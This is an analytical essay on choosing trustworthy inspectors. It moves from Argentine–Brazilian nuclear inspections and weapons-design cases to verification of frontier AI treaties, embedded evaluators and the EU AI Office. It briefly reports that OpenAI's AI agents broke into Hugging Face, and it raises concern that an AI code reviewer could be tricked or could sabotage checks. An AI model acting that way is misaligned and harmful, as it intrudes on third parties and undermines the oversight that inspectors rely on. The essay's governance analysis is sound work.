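Until the 1990s Argentina and Brazil were nuclear rivals outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A participant in their talks recalls in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session* that the first plan was for each country's nuclear energy commission to inspect the other's plants, without a new agency. The two countries exchanged lists of their facilities and material in January 1991 and began provisional inspections. In July they signed the agreement that created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

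ABACC says it sends Argentine inspectors to Brazil and Brazilian inspectors to Argentina to keep the results impartial. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes how it recruits them. Each country nominates its inspectors, and a commission with two members from each country appoints them. The inspectors are not full-time employees. They work in their own country's nuclear industry, and ABACC calls them up for particular missions. ABACC believes this industry work makes them better inspectors. Its permanent secretariat has six Argentines and six Brazilians, and the two top officials swap roles every year.

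In 2024 the agency had 53 Brazilian and 47 Argentine inspectors on its lists, and it used 27 of the Brazilians and 28 of the Argentines. They carried out 112 inspections and 61 visits to check facility designs. The inspection effort was 543 inspector-days, or about ten days for each inspector used. For the rest of the year these inspectors were free to work for their employers at home.

The argument from return implies that people in this position are about as dependent on their own country as an inspector can be. The system can tolerate this because their national loyalty favours honest findings. An Argentine engineer has no patriotic reason to overlook a Brazilian bomb programme, but could leak an enrichment technique to a competing industry at home. Both countries face this risk, which gives each some reason not to exploit it. The risk also helps explain why Brazil hides its centrifuges.

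ABACC's crossed inspections do not mix nationalities within a team. Two Argentines visiting a Brazilian plant share a government, so they belong near the bottom of the table above. The two governments could also agree to deceive everyone else, and Argentine and Brazilian inspectors could hardly be expected to expose that. The IAEA addresses both problems by inspecting jointly with ABACC, so that people from other countries check the same material.

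Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, argued in UNIDIR's *Disarmament Forum* (1999) that inspectors loyal to an impartial international organization can create more confidence than unilateral, bilateral or regional inspection. He had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is right for third countries, which have no inspector of their own in a bilateral scheme. For the two rivals, the chance to look inside each other's plants may be worth more than any neutral report. A United Nations document from 2025 describes the arrangement as having no parallel for reciprocal inspections, which means that no other pair of rivals has shown that the model works for them. Joint US–Chinese inspection of AI companies would start from much deeper distrust.

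### Nationality rules for challenge inspections

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that suspects another of cheating may request a challenge inspection. The convention's verification annex bars nationals of either state from serving as inspectors. The Director-General chooses the team from inspectors specially designated for such work and must keep it as small as the task allows.

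The accusing state may send an observer if the inspected state agrees. The observer can follow the inspection, contact the accusing state's embassy and make recommendations, which the team may ignore. The inspected state decides how much of the site the observer may enter. If it refuses the observer altogether, the final report records the refusal. This arrangement lets the accusing state see whether the team is doing a serious job without writing any of the findings.

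The ban excludes only two nationalities, so most of the OPCW's roughly 100 inspectors remain available. But it does not cover nationals of allied states. If the United States requested an inspection, a British inspector could serve on the team, and so could a national of the accused state's closest ally. The Director-General can avoid such choices but does not have to. Nobody knows how well the rule would work in a challenge inspection, since no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

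ABACC's crossed inspections make sense when two states have similar secrets and each can respond to a breach by closing its own plants to the other. In a challenge inspection under the convention, by contrast, the accused state gets no access to the accuser's plants in return, so it has good reason to keep the accuser's nationals out.

### When the secret is a weapon design

Neither approach suits the inspection of nuclear weapon designs, because so few people may see them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and forbids them to help any other state make such weapons. Kelley adds that spreading weapon designs would violate the IAEA's statute. The agency's inspectors come from more than a hundred other states and have no formal security clearance, so when it has had to deal with weapon designs, as in Iraq,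 it has relied on nationals of the nuclear-weapon states.

Kelley, an American, was one of them. In 1993 the IAEA had to check South Africa's claim that it had secretly built and dismantled nuclear weapons. Kelley, the only vetted weapons engineer on the agency's payroll, investigated the weapons work in about 30 days of fieldwork. Other inspectors spent hundreds of days reconciling the uranium accounts, which did not require knowledge of weapons.

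Libya revealed in December 2003 that it had a set of bomb drawings from Pakistan. IAEA member states agreed that two engineers with security clearances, Kelley and a French colleague, should examine them. The agency had no procedures for protecting the drawings, so the engineers had one day with them before they went to secure stores in the United States and Britain. The two then worked out which machines and explosives Libya would have needed to build the device, and Libya gave them access to about 20 facilities.

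The operation in Iraq was far larger. Kelley estimates that nuclear inspectors spent about 3,000 days in the field there between 1991 and 1995. The early teams included many Americans, nearly all from the intelligence branches of the US Department of Energy. From 1992 to 2004, one of the two deputy leaders was always seconded from an American national laboratory and also belonged to the intelligence community. These inspectors had rare and necessary skills, but an inspected state was especially likely to suspect them of also working for their own government.

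The weapons work in South Africa did not meet the standard of the two-person rule. Kelley was the only weapons expert on the team, and no one else had the training to tell whether he was mistaken or dishonest. His work is hard to check now because the IAEA lost the daily files in the late 1990s, and someone shredded the ones that turned up in 2008. Nothing suggests that Kelley was wrong, but the best account of his work is his own. The arrangement in Libya was better because two qualified people saw the drawings, and their governments had just quarrelled bitterly over the invasion of Iraq. However, both governments belonged to NATO, so a sceptic could count them as one.

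Five states can form ten pairs, but three of these consist of NATO allies, which leaves seven. If the inspectorate also treats Russia and China as partners, six remain. Each of the six needs a Western expert and a Russian or Chinese one, so either side could stop the work by declining to send anyone. An inspected state that could refuse whole nationalities might reduce the number to zero. The inspectorate therefore has the least freedom to build a balanced team where a false finding or a leak would be most dangerous.

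### The states left out

Governments without nuclear weapons can fairly object that they have to take the most serious findings on trust. The public conclusion about Libya was that the drawings were consistent with an implosion weapon and that the IAEA could not model whether the device would work. The experts' duty of secrecy prevented them from saying whether the drawings were accurate, and governments such as Indonesia's or Kenya's had no national who could have told them more.

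States have made a similar complaint about documents. In December 2002 Iraq gave the UN Security Council a declaration of some 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes. The Council's five permanent members, also the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, received the full text. The ten elected members had to wait for a version without the sensitive passages, and Syria, one of the ten, protested. The permanent members had also routinely received the nuclear inspectors' findings since the 1990s.

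The complaint was about more than status. Before the 2003 invasion, the United States argued that aluminium tubes ordered by Iraq were for centrifuges. Kelley reports that a Baghdad trading company then opened its files to two inspectors, and that the specifications matched the casing of an Italian rocket and were unsuitable for centrifuges. A nuclear-weapon state had been wrong about a central question, and the evidence that showed this was in commercial records. These contained no weapon designs, so inspectors with the right training could have read them, whatever country they came from.

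The five nuclear-weapon states have not always kept these secrets either. After the invasion, a US Army team released captured Iraqi documents on a public website. They included unredacted parts of a draft declaration with information on bomb design, which the inspectors had never shared beyond those five states. The IAEA's Iraq office asked Washington to take the material down, but it is unclear how many people had copied it by then.

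These are good arguments for keeping less information secret, but weak ones for letting more people see what stays secret. Each additional person who studies a bomb design adds to the chance of a leak, and the design will stay dangerous for decades. The excluded states have a much stronger claim to take part in everything else. In Libya, once the two engineers had turned the drawings into a list of machine tools and explosives, a mixed team could have used it to search the factories. The list would have needed careful editing, because it might have revealed something about the design.

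Technology might eventually let inspectors from other states help check the weapons themselves. An information barrier is a device that measures a component but displays only a simple answer, such as whether it contains more than an agreed amount of plutonium. The weapon's owner has to be sure that the device reveals nothing else, and the inspector has to be sure that nobody has rigged the answer, so each side has reason to doubt a device that the other handled last before the measurement. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. According to Kelley, Washington and Moscow might have accepted the remaining loopholes between themselves, but the risk of leaks to inspectors from non-nuclear states seemed too great, and nobody ever put the system into use. Britain and Norway began working on the problem in 2007 and built a prototype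 together.

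## Choosing inspectors for frontier AI developers

An inspectorate for artificial intelligence would have to guard secrets that mostly belong to companies. Frontier AI developers, the firms that build the most capable systems, want to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training methods, unreleased results and security details. No international inspectorate for AI exists yet, but researchers have published several plans for one. Since September 2026, two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have also been arranging for outsiders to work inside their companies.

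### Secrets an inspector can remember

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, and nobody can memorize a useful part of that. A thief would need a storage device or a network connection to copy the weights, so a watchful partner, exit searches and a cap on outgoing data all help prevent theft. The stakes are high because someone who steals the weights needs only chips to run the model, whereas someone who steals the drawings of a centrifuge still has to build one.

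A secret training method may fit into a single sentence. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, observes that such secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure. He cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. A rival who heard of such an idea could test it on one large server.

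Many ideas that do well in small tests fail at larger scale, and finding out which is expensive. An inspector who remembers only that a certain large experiment failed could save a rival months of work. Results can therefore be as valuable as methods, and they are easier to remember.

For now, these secrets age quickly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A method that puts a company ahead today may be ordinary in two years, so even a short cooling-off period gives some protection. If a treaty halted progress, the best methods at that point would remain the best, and an inspector's memory of them would stay dangerous for as long as the treaty lasted, which Scher and his colleagues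 think could be decades.

| Secret | Can an inspector memorize it? | Most useful safeguard | What could still get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No | Two-person access, no personal devices, a cap on outgoing data | A copy that hackers make later, after learning about the defences |
| Source code and training data | Only fragments | The same, plus software that reads the material in the inspector's place | The main idea behind the code |
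| Training methods | Often | Restricted viewing | Whatever the inspector must see to do the check |
| Unreleased results | Yes | Restricted viewing, and a cooling-off period while results age quickly | A general sense of who is ahead |
| Security details | In outline | Restricted viewing, and refusal of doubtful candidates | Weak points that anyone on site can notice |

### Who would inspect, and what they would see

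The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and supervision. The United States and China would lead the treaty through an Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate verification.

A member that suspects a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection. The inspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours, but would not have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Both parties would have to approve the inspectors, and the technical body would keep lists of approved people ready.

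At the IAEA and the OPCW, only the inspected state can refuse an inspector. Mutual approval would also let China, as the requesting party, reject someone it thought too friendly to American companies. A challenge inspection would need the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. Each could therefore protect its own companies in two ways, by voting against the inspection and by rejecting the inspectors. Agreeing on lists of inspectors in advance would weaken the power to reject them, as long as states could not remove names once a dispute had begun.

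Two of the draft's rules on secrecy are in tension. Inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the treaty, but the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, so that each can judge compliance for itself. If an honest inspector included an unnecessary detail in a report to the technical body, both governments would get it automatically, and a secret could reach a rival government without any disloyalty. The inspectorate would therefore have to protect secrets by limiting what inspectors saw and wrote down.

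Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose the widest access for inspectors. American and Chinese inspectors would work on site in each other's companies and could read internal messages, work logs, code and data on chip use. The companies already keep most of these records, and many also record employees' screens and keystrokes, so Choussat and Khoja think it would be simple to give inspectors permission to read them. Inspectors would have read-only access, so they couldn't change files, but they could still remember what they read or photograph the screen.

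These inspectors would openly work for their own governments, as the American inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory did. The inspected company would therefore have to assume that those governments would learn whatever the inspectors saw.

Scher would also put full-time auditors inside high-risk companies, but he leaves open who would employ them. He cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since 1978. He puts more faith in an AI system that would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and show humans only what bears on compliance. An auditor might learn that a program contained a new training algorithm without learning how it worked.

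An AI reviewer would serve the same purpose for code as an information barrier does for a warhead, with the same weakness that each side must trust it. Scher warns that outsiders would have to make sure that the right review took place every time and that the AI was competent, could not be tricked, and was not sabotaging the check.

An investigation in 2026 gives some idea of how well such software works. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers spent six days on site examining the attack. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Reconstructing an attack is harder than looking for one forbidden type of code,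 so this doesn't rule out Scher's idea. But false alarms would harm secrecy, because a human would have to look at the code after each one.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report of July 2025, have few concerns about visits to data centres. An inspector walking through one sees mainly what they came to check, which is the layout of the building, the equipment and the cables. The researchers worry that inspectors may notice more than their task requires, and advise states to keep military equipment away from AI data centres. The number of chips is a bigger limit on human inspection, since there are already millions. They would use people to check the hardware at the start, after maintenance and at random, and leave the rest to technical devices.

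Harack and his colleagues distinguish inspectors from "assessors", who would judge code, data or models inside a tightly controlled facility. An inspectorate could use this distinction when it hires. It would need many people to count chips, but that work takes fairly common skills and exposes few secrets. The strictest safeguards should apply to the few people with the very rare skills needed to read code, because their work could expose nearly everything.

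### Would foreign inspectors leak anything new?

Choussat and Khoja argue that letting a rival's inspectors into AI companies might not leak much more than already leaks today. The argument has four steps:

1. Ideas already leave AI companies when staff change jobs, publish research or post breakthroughs on internal chat.
2. If companies closed these gaps, a determined state could still bribe employees or break into computers.
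3. A rival state will therefore obtain most of what its inspectors would see.
4. Admitting the inspectors therefore costs little.

The first step is true, but it mainly describes how ideas move between companies in the same country. An idea that has reached another firm in San Francisco may not have reached the government in Beijing. Scher thinks that if companies stopped publishing and leaking their methods, outsiders could learn only from openly shared work, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier. The companies also act as if they still have secrets to lose. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people who said developers feared outside evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals.

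The second step has better support. Scher agrees that corporate security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. Like other private employers, AI companies can vet employees by checking references and criminal records, but they cannot search intelligence files, and American law generally forbids them from rejecting an applicant because of national origin.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. According to the indictment, he pasted text from internal files into a notes program on his work laptop and uploaded the results to a personal account. A colleague also scanned his badge at the office while he was in China. The case shows that an ordinary employee can get past company controls and steal secrets, but may later be prosecuted.

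The third step is the weakest. A resident inspector can ask the engineer who wrote the code, while a thief gets fragments and has to guess whether they are genuine and complete. Choussat and Khoja would let inspectors see everything a company's chief security officer can see. Inspectors would then learn which alarms the company had and what it failed to monitor, and their government could use this to steal the weights later.

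How much a disloyal inspector adds to the risk of a leak depends on how likely the developer's own staff are to leak. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 listed 470 contributors. Suppose they all know a certain secret, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing it to a particular rival state. The chance that at least one does so is a little over a third, and an inspector who reports to that state makes the leak certain. But if each contributor's chance is one in a hundred, the secret is already about 99% likely to be out, and the inspector adds almost nothing to the risk. Choussat and Khoja do not estimate the rate of leaks, and probably only the intelligence services involved could.

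The fourth step ignores that one side may lose more than the other. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An equal exchange of secrets would therefore have hurt the American side more, and they list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of the treaty they propose. The harm also depends on whether the treaty survives. While it held, a state could not openly use a stolen method in a large training run, but if it collapsed, that state could use everything its inspectors had learned.

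This claim is reasonable for methods that hundreds of employees already know, but unconvincing for security details. Inspectors should not have access to the weights at all.

### Pay and recruitment

Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They add that traditional inspectors come from fields with few private-sector alternatives, whereas AI companies would gladly hire an AI inspector.

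The sums are large for an international organization but small for the industry. A hundred inspectors would cost $50 million a year at $500,000 each, or $300 million at $3 million each. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating AI from inside companies, or at least $400 million a year combined. Member states could therefore raise the money, perhaps through a levy on developers. Persuading them to pay inspectors several times as much as the inspectors' supervisors would be harder.

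Higher pay would not create more experts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers. They also quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, as saying he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget to build a frontier model. An inspectorate that wanted 20 such people would need to recruit more than an eighth of them.

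Borrowing experts from governments would not solve this, because governments employ few of them. A ministry that had promised to lend an expert might have to borrow one from a company first. That inspector would have ties to the inspectorate, the sending state and the company, and the company would probably offer the best-paid job afterwards.

An inspectorate could avoid secondment for much of the work by hiring data-centre engineers, hardware specialists and auditors as career staff to count chips, check cables and compare electricity records. Relying on career staff to review training code would be much harder. Andersson Sundén et al. point out that AI capabilities change in cycles of six to 24 months, while the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work. A code reviewer who left the industry ten years ago might not recognize a forbidden method. For these few posts, the inspectorate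 would probably have to borrow some people from companies or universities, who would also bring recent knowledge.

### Loyalty to a company

Like a home government, a company can influence an inspector through the prospect of a later job, but the company can offer that job openly. An inspector earning $130,000 who hopes for a $500,000 job at the inspected company has a reason not to offend it. A competitor may also want to hire the inspector for what he or she has seen.

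Inspectors who used to work for an AI company may still own shares in it, because AI companies often pay staff partly in stock. They may therefore profit if an inspection delays a competitor, which could make them too harsh on other companies as well as too lenient on their old one. An engineer on loan from a direct competitor would look hard for violations, as Argentine inspectors do in Brazil, but would also recognize which of the inspected company's ideas could help their own employer.

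The inspectorate could require inspectors to sell such shares and forbid them to inspect a former employer. It could hardly bar them from inspecting every competitor of that employer, because then nobody with experience could inspect anyone. It would do better to let them inspect competitors but limit what they see.

A ban on joining an AI company for two years after service would be hard to enforce in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, because the state generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. A treaty would need matching national legislation, or the inspectorate would have to pay former inspectors to wait. Paying $500,000 a year to each of the roughly 67 former inspectors in the earlier example of three-year service would cost more than $33 million a year.

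### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are the closest thing today to resident AI inspectors. They are outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access to its systems or staff, under private arrangements governed by domestic law. The companies choose whom to admit, no government sends or receives evaluators, and the evaluators swear no oath to an international body. Their experience is evidence of how companies treat outsiders who are looking for problems, but not of how Chinese inspectors would behave in California.

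Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. Six days later Anthropic named Accenture as its first. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promised access comparable to an employee's, including the chance to watch models during training and speak directly to staff. It acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

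Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners, running a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will also pay for the evaluation directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

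On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with frontier AI companies and take no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture seems to fail the first condition, unless the joint group counts as insignificant. It may meet the second, since nobody has reported that its pay depends on the results. But even with a fixed fee, a firm that wants to keep a valuable partner has a reason to be lenient.

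An evaluator that takes no money from a company may still depend on it for access. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR was not paid for a recent assessment of an Anthropic model, but it disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. An international inspectorate would have an advantage if it had a treaty right of access and did not depend on the company's goodwill.

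Developers also worry about where evaluators will work next. One of Reuters's sources said that the measures under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers simultaneously. This would not stop an evaluator from changing companies the following month. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. Accenture could give each developer a separate team, but the managers above those teams might learn about several companies.

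OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November 2026 and chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to take part. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, while METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an inspector's.

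Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each individual assessor. This resembles an inspected state's right to refuse inspectors, but OpenAI also chose the organizations that send the assessors. If a state rejects too many IAEA inspectors, the agency can complain to its Board. An evaluator that objects to OpenAI's choices can complain publicly or leave, but it has no governing body that could press the company.

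Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI has approved in advance the employees they may talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, they must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee could hardly use this route to report a problem in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, also objected that the assessors could not read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

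Apollo's right to publish is also limited. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. An international inspectorate could copy this last rule, so that readers know something is missing even when the information stays secret. The chemical weapons inspectors do something similar when they record that a state has refused an observer.

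Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but these terms fall well short of that. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety employee, accused the company of quietly retreating from the promise. OpenAI had fired him, so he may have a grievance, but he had been its technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The published restrictions support his criticism whatever his motives. Choussat and Khoja want Chinese officials to read an American company's internal messages, but OpenAI will not let even evaluators it chooses itself read its messages.

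### The EU AI Office and its experts

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2026. The Commission may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, including members of a scientific panel. It can fine a company that refuses access.

These experts must be competent, able to work carefully and objectively, and independent of any provider of AI systems or models. Members of the scientific panel may not seek or take instructions from anyone in their work for the Office, and must publicly declare their interests. These rules appear stricter than Anthropic's arrangement, because a developer's business partner would struggle to qualify.

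The Act's criteria for these experts do not mention a security clearance. If an expert needs to see classified information, the Commission's general security rules apply, and the clearance process starts with the expert's home government. But a company's training method is normally a trade secret, not classified information, so an expert might see it without being vetted by any government. The Act protects such material through duties of confidentiality. The EU's founding treaty also binds EU officials to professional secrecy after they leave, which Article 100 of the UN Charter does not clearly do for UN staff.

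The Commission also borrows national officials, and the AI Office can use them as other departments do. The Commission's rules require these officials to serve only its interests and take no outside instructions. The test of independence from AI providers would not catch every conflict of interest. A French official, for example, may have no tie to Mistral, a French developer, but still work for a government that wants Mistral to succeed. The Office should therefore keep seconded officials away from evaluations of their own country's developers, and probably of those developers' closest competitors.

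The EU's arrangements would need strengthening before rival states could rely on them. But the public declaration of interests would be easy to copy, and a treaty could extend it to cover ties to governments.

### Four inspectors and one training run

A hypothetical inspection shows how the safeguards work together. A treaty limits training runs to 10²⁴ operations, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues. An American company declares that it trained a model on 1,000 H100 chips for 20 days, and China asks for confirmation. The inspectorate chooses four inspectors, one each from the United States, China, India and Brazil. Two are data-centre engineers and two specialise in model training.

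An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, but it usually achieves much less in training. The declared run would have used about 6.9 × 10²³ operations at 40% of full speed, which is under the limit, and about 1.04 × 10²⁴ at 60%, which is over it. The team therefore has to find out what fraction of full speed the chips achieved, as well as how many were used and for how many days.

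It could also check the result using the model's size and the amount of training text. For ordinary language models, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, the small pieces of text used in training. A model with 20 billion weights and 5.76 trillion tokens would also need about 6.9 × 10²³ operations. But the company may regard the numbers of weights and tokens as secrets.

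The inspectorate starts with **vetting**. It checks the four people's identities, careers and debts, and asks whether they own shares in AI companies. Suppose, as before, that 5% of candidates secretly serve a government, and that vetting catches half of them while wrongly rejecting 5% of the honest ones. Vetting then lowers the chance that the team includes at least one secret agent from about 18.5% to about 10%. The remaining risk is a well-prepared agent with a clean record, or an honest inspector whom someone recruits later.

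The right to refuse inspectors lets the two governments use what they know about candidates. American counter-intelligence might recognize the Chinese specialist and ask for someone else, but an agent unknown to both governments would still get through. The company might also press Washington to reject the specialist most likely to spot a false record, so the team could become safer but less competent.

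**Two-person access** means that nobody enters the data centre or opens a log alone. Each pair needs one engineer and one training specialist who know enough about each other's work to notice a trick. The partners can stop each other from photographing a screen, planting a device or changing a number, but not from remembering a training method that appears in the log.

Inspectors of different nationalities find it harder to agree on a false result. If the American and the Chinese inspector work as a pair, one has a national reason to find the run within the limit and the other has a national reason to find it above, so a result they both sign is more convincing than one signed by two allies. But either inspector may tell their government about the developer's method, and if the Indian and the Brazilian inspector see the same logs, two more governments might learn it. The second pair should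 therefore check only the chips and power supply.

Under **limits on return**, none of the four may join an AI developer or an intelligence service for two years. This makes leaking a secret in the hope of a job less attractive, but it doesn't stop an inspector from sharing the secret in conversation as soon as they get home. If the treaty has halted progress, the secret will also be just as valuable after two years.

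**Restricted viewing** addresses the leak directly by limiting what inspectors see. Harack and colleagues describe how a company can commit to its records without revealing them. The company gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the record. The inspectors then open a small random sample. In this case the company would commit to 480 hourly records, and a device that both sides had examined would show only the number of operations in each sampled hour.

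A small sample is enough because a large violation requires many false records. If the chips cannot run above 60% for long, the company could have crossed the limit only by understating the figure in at least 429 of the 480 hours. If the team picked three hours at random, all three records would be accurate only about once in 880 draws. The team needs a way to recognize a false record, such as repeating that hour of training inside the device or comparing the record with a power meter the team trusts. The team would not have to see the weights, the code or most of the logs.

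Someone could still rig the device or the meter, so the two-person rule remains useful for guarding them. The company might also have trained partly at a site it never declared. Even four loyal inspectors would then correctly report that the records showed a run below the limit. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in checking a ban on AI research, and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence services are the most likely to find them.
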